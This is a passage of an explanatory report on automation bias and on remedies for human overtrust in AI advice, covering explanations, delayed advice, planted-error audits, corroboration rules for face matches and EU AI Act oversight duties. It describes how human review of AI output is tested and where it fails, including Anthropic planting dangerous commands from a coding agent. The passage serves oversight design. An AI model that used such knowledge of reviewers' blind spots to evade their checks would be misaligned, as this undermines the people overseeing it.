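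Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's advice reduces overtrust. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice and others in which they increased it. A 2024 review that combined many experiments found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

An explanation can also misrepresent what the model did, and even an accurate one doesn't prove that the model's answer is correct. Some methods use a second, simpler model to approximate the first. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that if the simpler model matched the original perfectly, the original would already be understandable and need no separate explanation. If it doesn't match, its explanations may be wrong. They would rather have experts test whether a system's outputs are correct, though they accept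 that explanations can help developers find faults.

Explanations are most likely to help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. If a benefits program calculates that someone earned £1,420 in March, a link to the March payslip lets an official check the figure in seconds, while a chart showing that income contributed 62% to the decision doesn't help them check it. The official still has to open the link, and the doctors who put so much trust in answers with citations may not have opened the sources.

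### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether changing when an AI's advice appeared would make people think harder. They showed 199 people online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw the AI's confidence level when it was uncertain. Others had to choose first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

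Participants followed wrong AI advice less often when they had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when it appeared immediately. But they still followed some suggestions that were worse than what they would have chosen alone. The most effective designs were the least popular. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more on average, so an employer could see better results overall while some staff improved very little.

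These designs also slow work down. A 30-second wait on each of 200 cases adds an hour and 40 minutes to the day. Staff who resent the delay may look at something else until the advice appears, and those who have to answer first may enter anything to get past the screen.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice gives people something to compare it with, but does not show them which answer is right. Most participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation answered first and then deferred to a robot whose advice was random. Answering first is therefore more likely to help people who know the subject but tend to skip the work than people who cannot judge the answer.

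### Planting errors and choosing what to check

An organisation can measure how well its staff check AI output by planting known errors in it, as Anthropic did when it replaced harmless requests from its coding agent with dangerous commands. If an agency plants 50 errors and staff catch 15, the estimated catch rate is 30%, though with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 44%. The agency must also remove any planted error that staff miss, before it affects someone.

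Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by giving them more to find. Anthropic's test does not show whether this works, because it measured how often people refused a dangerous command, not whether repeated tests made them more careful. A high catch rate will also give managers false confidence if most of the planted errors are obvious.

Reviewers could also spend their time on the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the models' probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about three quarters of the time. If a program's confidence scores were that informative and 5% of its answers were wrong, the fifth of answers with the lowest scores would contain a little over half of the errors, compared with 20% for a randomly chosen fifth. This estimate assumes that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell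 curves of equal width.

The drawback is that nobody checks the remaining errors, including those made with the highest confidence. A separate measure of whether a case is unfamiliar could catch some of them. In Ventura and colleagues' study, one skin prediction had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. A clinic could send such a case to a specialist despite the high melanoma score.

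A system could also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. BrainFacts reports that after the knee scan study, the researchers used what they learned about the AI's errors to adjust the model so that it had fewer chances to bias clinicians. Withholding advice does not require clinicians to be willing to disagree with it. But they may come to treat the remaining advice as certain, and they will lose some correct advice if the system withholds too much.

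### When people reject good advice

A remedy that makes people catch more errors can still make their decisions worse. In an invented example, a program gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them.

| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18 | 80 | 98 |
| Staff get better at spotting wrong advice | 27 | 50 | 77 |
| Staff become more sceptical of all advice | 90 | 50 | 140 |

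Both remedies prevent 30 of the mistakes that come from following wrong advice. General scepticism adds 72 mistakes of the other kind, because there is so much more right advice to reject. If e is the system's error rate, each percentage point by which people follow less of the right advice cancels the benefit of following

(1 − e)/e

percentage points less of the wrong advice. This is 9 points when 10% of the advice is wrong and 49 points when 2% is. Scepticism therefore becomes more costly as systems improve. It can still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. If it did five times as much harm, general scepticism would reduce the total harm in the example from 418 units to 340.

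Many trials reveal little about whether a remedy also makes people reject correct advice. The traffic lights and accuracy ratings that raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points were tested in a trial where ChatGPT was wrong on half the cases, so doctors had relatively few chances to reject correct advice. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings did not make people less accurate on samples where the AI was right, but most people could classify those samples easily without help. A hospital or employer would need to test a remedy at its own system's error rate, and count both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

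### Rules about what a match can justify

Some remedies work even if people continue to overtrust a system. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. According to Eurasia Review, rules that followed from a 2024 court settlement bar the city's police from holding a line-up based only on a match, or seeking an arrest warrant based only on a match and the resulting line-up. The rules also require detectives to document independent, reliable evidence and a supervisor to review it.

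Eurasia Review suggests a test that any police force could use. An investigator removes the software's suggestion from the case file and asks what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. In Jalil Richardson's case, both line-up identifications would also have to be removed, because police would not have shown his photograph to the witnesses without the software's match. Based on the published accounts, nothing else would connect him to the stolen car.

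The test works only if the file shows where the name came from. Officers in two Maryland counties heard that someone had "recognized" Kimberlee Williams, so they might have counted the software's suggestion as independent evidence. Police also have to follow the rule, but a supervisor or judge can more easily check whether a detective listed a bank record or fingerprint than whether the detective thought carefully about a photograph.

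The Western Australian Police Force has a similar rule for live cameras. Its policy is that an alert "is not, by itself, grounds to arrest or exercise powers". Officers first compare the images and may then speak to the person to confirm their identity. This suits a system that looks for people police already want to find, because officers can check the person's name and documents. It works less well if officers explain the documents away, as happened to Jason Killinger in Reno.

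The trial led to 122 arrests. The published totals do not show how many of the nine people the cameras misidentified had to stop and prove who they were. The force is evaluating the trial internally. The state's information commissioner, OIC WA (2026), said that police did not invite it to any formal consultation and that it had no input into the trial's design.

### A warning and a corroboration rule compared

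A hypothetical example shows how a warning and a rule like Detroit's could affect the same system. A police force runs 1,000 face searches. Each produces one name, which is right in 600 searches and wrong in 400. With neither remedy, detectives arrest 90% of the people correctly named and 30% of those wrongly named.

A warning then reduces arrests of innocent people by a third, which is within the range of improvements in Vicente and Matute's experiments. It also makes detectives drop a few good cases. Under the corroboration rule, detectives find independent evidence against 75% of the guilty people and, by coincidence, against 2% of the innocent ones.

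| | Guilty people arrested | Innocent people arrested |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 540 | 120 |
| Warning | 520 | 80 |
| Corroboration rule | 450 | 8 |
| Corroboration rule, ignored in one case in ten | 459 | 19 |

If detectives got used to the warning and it lost half its effect, they would arrest 100 innocent people instead of 80. The corroboration rule works no matter how much they trust the software, and the rule prevents most wrongful arrests even if they sometimes ignore it.

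Compared with the warning, the rule spares 72 innocent people but leaves 70 guilty people free, at least until police find more evidence. If each name takes five hours to investigate, the force also needs 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time detectives. The result depends heavily on how easy the evidence is to find. If detectives could corroborate only 40% of the correct matches, they would arrest 240 guilty people, and the choice between the rule and the warning would be much harder.

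Corroboration also takes time that a driver with five seconds to brake doesn't have. Other measures can reduce the harm of an error without relying on anyone to notice it. A company can let a coding agent work on a copy of its database, so that a mistaken deletion leaves the original intact. A benefits agency can require staff to recalculate a debt from original payslips before it takes money from someone's wages. These measures also slow work down, so they make most sense where mistakes are serious or hard to reverse.

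### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, public benefits and policing. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls "automation bias".

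Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but making people aware of it may not achieve much on its own, since the general warning had little effect in Vicente and Matute's third experiment. Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills supervisors need. A company might therefore show its staff a warning and give them a button to reject the output without finding out how many errors they catch. Planting errors and counting how many the staff catch would give better evidence of whether the oversight works.

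The EU's data protection law leaves a similar gap. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Kupfer and colleagues argue that a person must actively assess the case rather than passively approve the decision. Both can end with the same click, so an outsider may find it hard to tell which took place.

Article 14 has a more concrete rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities if it considers this requirement disproportionate. Two reviewers comparing the same photographs could both mistake a lookalike for the right person. If each independently made this mistake 60% of the time, both would confirm 36% of such matches. According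 to Eurasia Review, the Act also bars police from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on an authorised live face search.

Companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Most were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

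### Notice, records, appeals and error counts

Some errors will get past every check, so the people they harm need a way to correct them. Those people first have to know that software was involved. A useful notice would identify the system, state its conclusion and the information it used, and explain how to challenge the result. The agency would also have to make sure the notice arrived. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, could have tried another address before it recorded fraud against people who had not replied.

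Accused people also need the records behind the accusation. For a face search, Eurasia Review lists the original image, the other candidates where the law allows their disclosure, the conditions of the search, the reviewer's judgement and each later step that relied on the match. A defendant could use these to show that the picture was blurred or that another candidate scored almost as high. Access would still matter even if England abolished its presumption that computers work properly, because without the records a defendant may not know what to ask about.

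An appeal process can work well for some people and fail others. In the earlier example of 80 uncaught errors about poor people, only a tenth of those affected appealed, and the agency corrected six errors. If free advice and a simple form raised that share to 40%, with the same success rate, the agency would correct 24. It would probably also receive more appeals against correct decisions, and would need enough staff to hear all the appeals without long delays.

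Agencies should publish how many errors they find, but successful appeals are a poor measure of the total. Re-examining a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged works better. If an agency audits 300 of 10,000 such decisions and finds 12 errors, it can estimate an error rate of 4%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 7%. That implies around 400 errors in the 10,000 decisions. If 30 other people had won appeals, the appeals would have revealed about one error in 14.
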